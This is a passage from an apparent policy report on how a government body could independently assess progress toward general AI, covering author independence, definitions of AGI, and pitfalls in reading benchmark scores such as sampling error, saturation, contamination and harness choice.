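The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, task length would grow by about 35% to 70% in the three months the panel took to write its report, and by 10 to 54 times in the 23 months of GAO's project. GAO's method will age well because it contains few measurements of models, but a GAO report on general AI that used the same procedure would be badly out of date on publication.

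A fast report has usually had fewer critical readers, though, and governments that had no part in it will find it easier to ignore. One solution is to review different parts at different speeds. Definitions, methods and rules change slowly and deserve a long public review. Test results can go through a short technical check and appear within weeks. Bengio's team did something similar with the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, publishing an update on capabilities in October 2025 and another on safeguards a month later, rather than waiting for the next annual edition.

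Many of the people who know frontier models best have a conflict of interest because they work for the companies that build them, own shares in those companies or hope to work there. Excluding all of them would produce a report with elementary mistakes. The UN panel's limits on nationality can also exclude experts. The panel says that companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, but only four of its 40 members are listed under those two countries.

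Company staff should provide evidence and review drafts, but they should not decide the report's conclusions. Bengio and colleagues sent their draft to 18 companies and similar organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but the writers decided what to do with the comments. An engineer at a developer is well placed to point out that a tester misconfigured a model, but should not decide whether that model "approaches" general AI. Some people outside industry also have conflicts of interest, such as a researcher whose grants depend on alarm about AI or a commentator known for calling it a fad. Readers should know about those interests too.

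Access is the hardest to reconcile with independence, because developers can punish an unwelcome result by withholding the next model. Testers may worry about this even if no developer threatens it. Testing only publicly sold models would remove the dependence, but it would probably understate progress because, as the UN panel noted, leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed their own risk thresholds. A written agreement covering several future models is better than relying on developers' goodwill or testing only public models, because a developer would have to break it openly to retaliate.

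No single body does well on all of this, so it makes sense to divide the work. A legislature can commission the report and guarantee its funding. An independent panel can write it and control the final text. A testing institute can supply measurements, and officials can supply classified evidence and comments. Congress has already assigned the January report to the Pentagon committee, but the committee could still ask outside scientists to write the findings on the state of AI, and it could publish their text unedited next to its own plans.

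### What companies must disclose and what they have promised

Disclosure laws now give an official author some material, but lawmakers wrote them to control risks rather than to measure progress. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, large developers must publish their methods for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days and send it summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. These summaries are useful because a company's most capable model may be unreleased, but they are confidential, so an author elsewhere would have to ask for them. The law doesn't require developers to disclose how much of a given job, such as an accountant's, their models can do.

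The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce its demands for documents from developers of general-purpose models. If the documents are not enough, it can test the models itself and demand access to source code. It can use these powers to check that developers obey the EU's AI Act and to investigate large-scale risks, but not to survey AI progress in general. The powers also do not help an American committee.

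The US government briefly had its own reporting rule. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, described how the Biden administration would make developers report safety test results under a law meant for national emergencies. The rule rested on an executive order that President Trump rescinded in January 2025, as GAO has noted. A series of annual reports should not depend on a power that one official can revoke.

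The federal government now relies on voluntary arrangements. In August 2026 the White House finalised a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). As of 10 September, it had not released the text (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Without the text, outsiders can't judge how thorough the tests are. Hacking is also only one of the abilities that matter for general AI.

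On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). They were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The auditors will therefore have had about a month to work by the time the Pentagon committee's report is due. They will check whether a company manages its models safely, so a pass or fail will not show how capable the models are.

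An author who wants to know how near general AI is will need to negotiate for other things: time with the best unreleased model, complete records of test runs, including the failures, and internal data on how much research is done by AI systems. None of these arrangements guarantees that a government body writing about overall progress will get them.

### Rules to settle before drafting begins

1. **Final text.** Name the people who decide the wording. Officials, companies and foreign governments may comment, but they may not edit.
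2. **Comments.** Publish every comment from a government or company with the authors' reply, leaving out only trade secrets and classified details.
3. **Interests.** Have authors and reviewers declare their employers, shares, funding and job offers from the past three years, and keep the declarations public and current. Nobody with a financial stake in a developer may draft findings about its models or a competitor's.
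4. **Reviewers.** Let people who expect general AI soon and people who doubt it each nominate some of the reviewers.
5. **Job security.** Appoint authors until the report is out and one update has followed. Allow removal only for misconduct, with published reasons.
6. **Money.** Secure the whole budget at the start, including the cost of testing, so that nobody can stop an unwelcome report by cutting the second year's funds.
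7. **Access agreements.** Before testing, agree in writing which models the testers will get, including unreleased ones, for how long and with which safeguards switched off. Give the developer ten working days to correct facts and mark secrets, but no right to block publication.
8. **Access statements.** Next to each test result, give the model version, who ran the test, who paid, and anything the developer refused to provide.
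9. **Secret evidence.** Mark every public finding that depends on classified material, and have a cleared reviewer from outside the department check it.
10. **Dissent.** Let any author publish a short disagreement with a named finding in the same document.
11. **Policy.** Keep findings in a separate chapter from policy options, and finish the findings first.
12. **Publication.** Fix the date in advance. If the authors have finished and a minister delays the report, they may publish the unclassified part themselves.

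## Defining general AI so that progress can be checked

Once a body has its rules, it needs a definition of general AI. People already disagree about whether general AI has arrived. After OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither named a definition, a test or a threshold. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called such claims premature, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. All three could be right, because AI became general several years ago by some older definitions and still lacks essential faculties by others, as Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*.

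Much of the disagreement over progress toward general AI is about what the term means, so more testing won't settle it. A usable definition specifies which tasks count, which people the system has to match and how many failures are allowed. With such a definition, two officials who distrust each other should reach the same verdict from the same results.

### Definitions based on work

The best-known economic definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes general AI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Governments care about work and already collect statistics on it.

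But the charter has no scoring rule, and anyone writing one has to make choices that change the result. "Most" work could mean most hours, most wages or most occupations. A system that can do a lawyer's job but not a carer's will look more advanced if the official counts wages rather than hours. The charter doesn't exclude physical work, so a system without a body might never qualify. In *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper on levels of general AI, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) add that abilities such as emotional intelligence may have no clear economic value.

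METR, a research group that tests AI agents, closes some of these gaps in its briefing *AGI* by excluding physical work and setting a standard of quality. It uses "AGI" for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, even on complex projects that take months. An official would still have to decide how to count the work.

OpenAI now puts less weight on general AI than it did in its charter, according to Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), so an official who quotes the charter should give its date.

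### Levels of performance and breadth

Morris and colleagues rate a system on its performance compared with people and on the range of tasks it can do. At their lowest level of AI, "Emerging", a system performs as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system at least the 90th and an "Exceptional" system at least the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

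To earn a level, a general system has to perform at that level on *most* cognitive tasks. It can do better or worse on the rest, so a single weak ability need not disqualify it. The exception is the ability to learn new skills, which Morris and colleagues treat as a prerequisite for generality.

"Levels of AGI" rated ChatGPT and its rivals as "Emerging" as of September 2023. It describes "Competent" as the best match for many earlier definitions of general AI, but places OpenAI's labour-replacement threshold two levels higher, at "Exceptional". Two honest officials could therefore disagree about whether the same system is general AI just because they had read different documents.

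Morris and colleagues did not say what share of tasks counts as "most", and they acknowledged that nobody could classify systems unambiguously without a standard set of tasks. Their scale also has only two categories for breadth, narrow and general. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) instead proposed five levels of generality, which depend on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied they are (*Defining AI Agents*, 2026). These levels would help an official track progress, because a system could learn hundreds of new kinds of task without changing columns in the Google DeepMind table.

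### Cognitive profiles

Psychologists have spent over a century dividing human intelligence into abilities that they can test separately. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies one such scheme, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, to AI. It defines general AI as AI that equals or surpasses the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its test covers ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means general AI.

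| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

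The rows are more informative than the total. A third of GPT-5's 30-point gain came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero. Both models scored zero for storing new memories. Developers partly work around that weakness by giving a model a very long text to read each time, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

It would be wrong to report that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to general AI. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice, and the last points may be much harder to gain than the first. They also say that 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested area, so many well-educated adults would fall short. People grade much of the test by hand, so different graders can reach different totals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition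 leaves unclear whether a system only has to perform well when someone prompts it.

The 57% score is also old. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although OpenAI has released stronger models since. An official who cites 57% as the current state of AI may be understating it.

Google DeepMind published its own scheme in March 2026 in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which lists ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these building blocks.

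In this method, testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty, ideally private ones that it can't have seen in training. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they work out what percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues do not combine the ten results into one score, and they have not published a profile of any real system. They found large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

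Their comparison group differs from the one Morris and colleagues chose, and this can change the result. Most people who finished secondary school can't program, so a system could beat the median person in that group by writing a very simple program. Morris and colleagues would compare it only with adults who can program. "Above the 50th percentile" means little in an official report unless the reader knows which people the testers sampled.

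The tools a system can use also affect what a test measures. A history test no longer measures what a system remembers if the system can search the web. Burnell and colleagues still prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools, since that is what people will use, but they want the human participants to have the same tools.

### Legg's "minimal AGI"

On Google DeepMind's podcast, in *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg said that an artificial agent counts as minimal AGI if it can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". He would test for it in two stages. In the first, the system attempts a large set of tasks, perhaps thousands, on which testers know how people typically perform. If it fails any of them, it isn't minimal AGI. If it passes, a team with full access to the system's internals spends a month or two looking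 for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. If they find none, the system qualifies.

The second stage guards well against hype because a developer can't prepare for questions that nobody has written yet. But the result depends on how hard the team looks for failures. A larger team with another six months might find one that the first team missed, so an official would have to fix the team's size, time and budget beforehand. The rule is also so strict that an ordinary person might fail it, because many people can't do something that most people can, such as tell red from green or follow a tune.

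Legg separates minimal AGI from "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human thought, including the invention of new physics. The DeepMind Institute, an essay platform that Legg co-directs, defines general AI in its launch essay as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, which sounds closer to full AGI. An official who quotes a Google DeepMind forecast needs to check which of these definitions it uses.

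### The OECD's scales

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has built a scheme for governments, while the other schemes come from companies and researchers. *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* describes nine scales. Three cover seeing and acting in the physical world: vision, robotic intelligence and the manipulation of objects. The other six are language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, critical thinking (together with metacognition), and a combined scale for knowledge, learning and memory. A group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing experts helped develop them over five years, and 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024.

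Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving information, as Google Search does. At level 5, AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. Each level describes a different kind of performance in words, so a minister can understand a rating without knowing any benchmark.

The experts rate AI at the highest level where it performs robustly and reliably. An impressive demonstration isn't enough if the system often fails when someone repeats it. The experts use formal tests where they exist, along with competitions and studies of particular systems. The higher levels often lack a good test, so the experts rely on their own judgement there.

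The experts finished the current ratings in November 2024, before GPT-5 was released. They put AI at level 3 on four scales (language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory) and at level 2 on the other five. The OECD planned its first update for the start of 2026 and monthly surveys of an expert panel after that, so authors should check for newer ratings before quoting these.

The OECD suggests that level 5 on all nine scales could mark human-level general intelligence. This definition would have two problems. First, a rating describes the best that AI as a whole can do, and the best system for language may not be the best at handling objects, so nine level 5 ratings could describe nine specialised systems. Second, the scales include robotics, whereas Morris, Hendrycks and their colleagues count only cognitive abilities. A system could match people at every kind of desk work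 and still fall short of the OECD's standard because it handled objects poorly.

The OECD also acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. Even so, this is the scheme a government body could most easily reuse. Human abilities change slowly, so the scales should stay useful much longer than the ratings. A panel could rate AI again on 2026 evidence without inventing a method, and add a column showing the best level that any *single* system reaches.

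### One system under each definition

A hypothetical system scores 95% on nine of the ten abilities on Hendrycks's list and 5% on the tenth, long-term memory storage. In this example, a score of 95% is above the level of most skilled adults, and 5% is far below it. The system's mean score is (9 × 95 + 5)/10 = 86%, and its lowest score is 5%.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the ordinary mean because it lets strength in one ability make up for failure in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, gives an extreme case, in which a system with no ability to store memories still earns nine points for being fast. Fourati's alternative is a family of means. For *n* scores *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>n</sub>, the formula is

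*M*<sub>p</sub> = ((*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + *s*<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>)/*n*)<sup>1/p</sup>

With *p* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary mean, which is 86% for the hypothetical system. Lower values of *p* penalise weak abilities more. The system's score falls to about 71% as *p* approaches 0 (the geometric mean) and about 34% at *p* = −1 (the harmonic mean). As *p* falls without limit, the score approaches the minimum, about 5%. Fourati proposes averaging the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives this system about 66%.

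By that measure GPT-5 scores 24%, compared with its total of 58% in an earlier version of Hendrycks's paper. The lower number also depends on arbitrary choices, though it looks more rigorous. A true geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaced GPT-5's zero for memory storage with one millionth and got 16%. Using one ten-thousandth would have given about 25%. Fourati also notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on a hard reasoning benchmark, but two percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

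The definitions give the hypothetical system quite different verdicts:

| Definition | Rule | Nearly general? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Unknown: depends how much work needs new long-term memories |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent" | Matches the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks and can learn new skills | Yes on the count of tasks, doubtful on learning |
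| Hendrycks and colleagues | Mean of ten abilities, with 100% as the threshold | Yes, at 86% |
| Fourati | Average over stricter and stricter means | No, at about 66% |
| Burnell and colleagues | Lags behind people in none of ten faculties | No |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Fails at nothing people can typically do | No |
| OECD | Level 5 on all nine scales | No |

Hendrycks and colleagues would themselves object to the result in their row. They warn that a system with a 90% total and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the profile with the total. The verdict from Burnell and colleagues is less secure than it looks, because they count factual knowledge as part of memory. If testers average the memory tasks, a system that knows many facts could get a decent memory score while remembering nothing new. The average would then hide the gap within the memory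 score, where readers are less likely to notice it.

Suppose instead that the weak ability is hearing. The mean is still 86% and the minimum still 5%, but the system is far more useful, because it can learn a job over several months and work from written documents. This is a good reason not to use the minimum as the test of generality. A deaf person may score close to zero on auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that they lack general intelligence.

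The choice of formula also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. If the original system's memory score rises from 5% to 50%, its ordinary mean rises by only 4.5 points, to 90.5%, while its harmonic mean rises from 34% to 87%. One official could therefore report little progress and another a breakthrough from the same results. To prevent this, an author should publish the separate scores and, if combining them, choose the formula before the results come in.

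### Capability, adoption and effect

Some definitions of general AI specify economic results rather than what a system can do. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly defined it as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and METR lists a definition that requires world economic growth of 10%. Both would be easy to check, but neither directly measures a system's capability. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone generated billions of dollars without being intelligent. A very capable system could also earn little if the law kept it out of hospitals and courts, or if competition drove its price down to the cost of running it.

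Capability, adoption and effect require different evidence. In tax preparation, for example, a test can measure capability, or whether an AI system can prepare a company's return correctly. Measuring adoption, or how many accountants let the system do this, requires a survey or sales records. Any effect on the price of tax returns or on accountants' work may take years to appear in official statistics, where it will be mixed with the effects of other causes.

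Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan explain why AI's capabilities and effects can move at different speeds in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what the systems can do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise note that a general technology transforms a society only if it also keeps improving, spreads throughout the economy and leads to further inventions.

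If they are right, it is hype to report that AI will soon replace accountants because it passed an accounting test, and dismissal to report that AI can't do accounting because accountants still have jobs. Morris and colleagues avoid both errors by defining general AI by what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. A report on how near general AI is should do the same, and cover adoption and effects in a separate chapter with their own evidence.

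### "Super Intelligence" as an official word

The US government's new term for AI, "Super Intelligence", adds to the confusion. President Trump told federal agencies to use it in an executive order of 29 September 2026. The order did not change the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest, and Morris and colleagues reserve the term for general systems that outperform everyone. Legg told the Google DeepMind podcast that every definition he had tried had some significant problem.

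Calling ordinary software "artificial general intelligence" may lead readers to think it is smarter than any person. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If officials ever need to warn Congress about a system that does surpass people at almost everything, readers may take it for ordinary software because the same term has already been applied to office software. Congress wrote the term into Section 1535, so the Pentagon committee has to explain what it takes the term to mean. The committee could avoid this confusion by using the term once, saying that it means AI of any kind, and then describing each system by what it can do.

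### A threshold or a profile

A single threshold is useful to a government because a legislature can attach a duty to it, such as a briefing within 30 days, and anyone can check later whether the report was wrong. Voters and ministers also find a single answer easier to remember than ten separate ones.

But a single threshold is a poor measure of danger or usefulness. Ben Goertzel, who helped establish the term "artificial general intelligence", told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". Morris and colleagues worry that a system could become expert in chemical engineering before it can reason well about ethics, which could happen long before it met any definition of general AI. Hendrycks and colleagues treat AI that could attack a power grid as a separate category, which may arrive before or after general AI.

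Most people can also fail a threshold based on human performance. Suppose an official requires a system to beat the median person in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would pass. But people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so more would pass, though most still wouldn't.

A profile shows where a system is strong and where it is weak, and it stays useful if readers later change their minds about the definition. Critics can fairly reply that it avoids the question. Congress asked about systems that "approach or achieve" general AI, and a table of ten scores doesn't show whether any system does. Worse, readers can quote whichever score supports their view, such as mathematics for an enthusiast or memory for a sceptic, and the authors never have to commit to an answer.

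That criticism is right about a report that publishes only a profile. A government body can address it by choosing two or three definitions before testing starts, then publishing the profile with a verdict under each definition. For the hypothetical system, an official could write: "This system outperforms most skilled adults in nine of the ten abilities we tested. It therefore meets our broad definition, which requires eight. It does not meet our strict definition, which allows no serious weakness, because it cannot retain what it learns. We would change the second verdict if it learned an unfamiliar job over three months as well as a typical new employee does."

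Answering the question under two definitions lets Congress see that one missing ability accounts for the different answers, which a single verdict would hide. But because the authors choose the definitions, they have power over the result. They should therefore explain why they chose eight abilities rather than seven or nine. If they change a definition in a later edition, they should also report the result under the old one for at least a year.

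## Reading benchmark scores

Whichever definition of general AI an official uses, the verdict depends on test results, and most results reach officials as a single percentage in a company's announcement. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it also scored 70.3% on the same benchmark with different software around the model. An official can use either number, but only after finding out what it measures and what could have distorted it.

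### What the percentage counts

In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays simple two-dimensional games without being told the rules or the goal. Testers score it by comparing the number of actions it needs at each level with a human baseline. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, explains that the baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level. A model gets 100% only if it completes every level in no more actions than the baseline, so the score is not the share of games it wins.

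A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 is harder to reach than it sounds. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored only about 48% on the public games. Some people gave up, and about half of those who finished a level needed more actions than the median. A minister who hears that "humans score 100%" might wrongly conclude that a model at 60% is far below an ordinary person.

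Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from a Stanford University institute, can be misread in a similar way. One passage says that performance on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, rose from about 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025. Elsewhere in the same chapter, leading models of late 2025 score about 76% or 77%. The passage probably describes a chart on which 100% means the human baseline. An official who read the near-100% figure as the share of tasks solved would overstate the result by more than 20 percentage points.

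### How much chance can move a score

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of those it could have included, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. For a score *p* on *n* independent questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A score of 80% on 200 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or about 2.8 points. Roughly 95% of the time, the true rate lies within two standard errors of the score, which in this example is between about 74% and 86%.

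| Questions | A benchmark of about this size | Standard error at a score of 80% | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | FrontierMath Tier 4, at launch | 5.7 points | 69% to 91% |
| 200 | GPQA Diamond | 2.8 points | 74% to 86% |
| 2,500 | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.8 points | 78% to 82% |

If one model scores 80% and another 75% on separate sets of 200 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 4.2 points, so the 5-point lead could easily be luck. If both models answered the same 200 questions, the official can compare them using only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Suppose the leader got 15 questions right that its rival missed, and the rival got 5 right that the leader missed. The standard error of the lead then falls to about 2.2 points, and the lead is unlikely to be luck. This is a good reason to ask testers for each model's result on every question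 as well as the totals.

The simple formula fails for scores near 100%. For 49 right answers out of 50, it gives an upper limit of about 102%. A better method, the Wilson interval, gives a range of about 90% to 99.6%. A perfect score also needs a margin of error. If a model makes no mistakes on *n* questions, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 1.5% for 200 questions.

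Chance also affects scores more than the formula suggests when questions come in groups. A model that misunderstands a game will probably fail several of its levels, so 50 games with six levels each provide less evidence than 300 separate tasks. Stanford HAI notes that audits have found many widely used benchmarks don't report statistical significance, so officials often have to work this out themselves.

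### Saturation and faulty questions

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. ARC-AGI-1, the oldest test in its series, is an example. ARC Prize's *Results* lists nine releases from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between September and mid-November 2026 that all scored 98.5%. The test can still separate weaker models, since one from NVIDIA scored 22.7% in October.

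A saturated test makes progress look as if it has stopped. Between GPT-6 in September and GPT-6.2 in November, OpenAI's scores barely changed on two older tests, staying at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and rising from 95.0% to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. On the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, where scores were further from the maximum, Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 70.3%.

AI models now reach high scores on new tests very quickly. As of December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified on ARC-AGI-2 scored 37.6%. Less than a year later, GPT-6.2 reached 95.8%. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of questions at the edge of expert knowledge, was meant to remain difficult for years, but Stanford HAI found that frontier models gained 30 percentage points on it in one year. By the end of 2025, they had also reached or come close to the human baseline on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science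 questions. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on a revised version of Tier 4, the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its report two months before that announcement, so a benchmark record taken from the report describes an earlier generation of models. An official can safely quote the record as a minimum, with its date, because later models can't lower it. Presenting a July figure as the state of AI in January would dismiss any progress made in between.

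When a test saturates, its makers often publish a harder version with almost the same name. Stanford HAI reports a best 2025 score of 66.3% on OSWorld, which tests whether agents can use a computer. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0. The difference of about 6 points doesn't measure progress, because the two versions contain different tasks. Astra is better compared with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7% on OSWorld 2.0 and took nearly twice as long per task.

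Mistakes in a test can also limit how high a system scores. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a system that gets every question right will score 95%. Stanford HAI reports "error rates up to 42%" on well-known benchmarks, the highest being for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But the axis of its chart is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty. If it means that here, far fewer than 42% of all the questions are faulty, and an official who repeats the figure as an error rate would be dismissing years of valid results. A government body can check a benchmark by having an expert read a random sample of the questions that the best models get wrong.

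### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It often happens by accident, because developers train models on text from the web and people post benchmark questions there. A contaminated model may reproduce an answer from its training data that it could not have worked out. Developers can also tune a model to a test on purpose. Critics accused Meta of using special variants of its Llama 4 model to climb a leaderboard and said it might also have trained on test questions, which the company disputed.

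Keeping the questions secret is the best defence. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a fully private and a semi-private set of tasks, and the organisers report record scores only on those two. A semi-private set is less secure because testers have to send the tasks to a company's servers to test its models. Secrecy can't prevent a model from learning the style of a benchmark. Some models have used the correct colour code for ARC puzzles when the prompt included nothing about colours, which suggests they had seen many similar puzzles.

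FrontierMath scores need extra care because OpenAI paid for much of the benchmark's creation and received many of the problems, as its maker, Epoch AI, acknowledged in 2025. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems, but an official who cites OpenAI's 98% score should ask how the model did on problems the company had never received.

Testers can look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on public and private questions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones with the same setup. The gap might come from contamination, or the public games might be easier. Testing people on both sets would help to show which, because if they do equally well on both, contamination becomes the better explanation. Testers can also write new questions of the same kind. If a model scores 90% on the old questions and 70% on 200 new ones, the standard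 error of the new score is only about 3 points, so chance can't explain the drop and the official should report 70%.

### Weak elicitation and the choice of setup

Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools and computing time. When it is weak, the score understates what the model can do. OpenAI investigated such a case in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol did surprisingly badly on ARC-AGI-3. Its researchers found that the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

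OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and the other summarised old messages instead of deleting them. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the mechanism is plausible and other testers can repeat the experiment.

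Outside researchers went much further. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a computer program, test the program against what happened and use it to plan. With two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, they scored 99% on the public games. They reran the games with low scores on a stronger model and kept the higher result, which can only raise the total. Even so, 99% is far above the 0.43% and 0.18% that ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had reported on the semi-private games only a few months earlier. An official who concluded in May that AI could not learn unfamiliar games would have been judging the software used to run the models as well as the models themselves.

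A test may be understating a model's ability if the score keeps rising as the tester allows more time, or if failures have a simple cause such as lost memory. More reasoning does not always raise the score. On ARC Prize's standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, 17.5% on the low setting and 62.7% on the maximum. A tester who tried only the low setting would have greatly understated its ability.

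The Decoder reported that ARC Prize defended its standard setup by arguing that developers' own settings would make comparisons unfair. ARC Prize has since added a second setup, the Provider Adapter, which uses each developer's own tools for managing memory. It reports results from the two setups separately and labels them.

| Model | Standard setup | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
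| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads on the adapter. ARC Prize's results table does not name the setup for Fable's 97.7%, but the other top scores in the table match those from the adapter. A report on which company is ahead has to name the setup, because the ranking may otherwise reflect one company's choice of test.

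The choice of setup also affects how large a gain looks. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how OpenAI announced an era of general AI based on the 99.9%. Comparing that number with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard setup, counts the change of software as progress in the model. The matching comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, an eightfold rise in two months, which is still evidence of very fast progress. The 99.9% was also the best result from six reasoning settings, which averaged about 98%.

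The right setup depends on the question. A score with the adapter is better evidence of what a customer can get from the model, because the adapter resembles the product. A fixed setup is better for measuring change over time, as long as the tester doesn't alter it. Neither score shows that a model is generally intelligent. ARC Prize says that Astra's result is not proof of general AI, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals.

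An official could sign the following statement. "In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle games, with software suited to that model, and 70.3% with the software used for every developer's models. A score of 100% means solving every level in no more moves than the median person who solved it. The test does not cover open-ended work. We would withdraw this finding if the model scored much lower on a new set of secret games."

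### One try or every try

Most benchmarks credit a model for a right answer on one try, but an employer needs to know whether it will be right every time. Suppose a tester writes 500 questions that people find easy, starting from questions that some model has already got wrong. The best model answers 97% correctly on a single try. If it must answer a question correctly five times in a row to get credit, its score falls to 86%.

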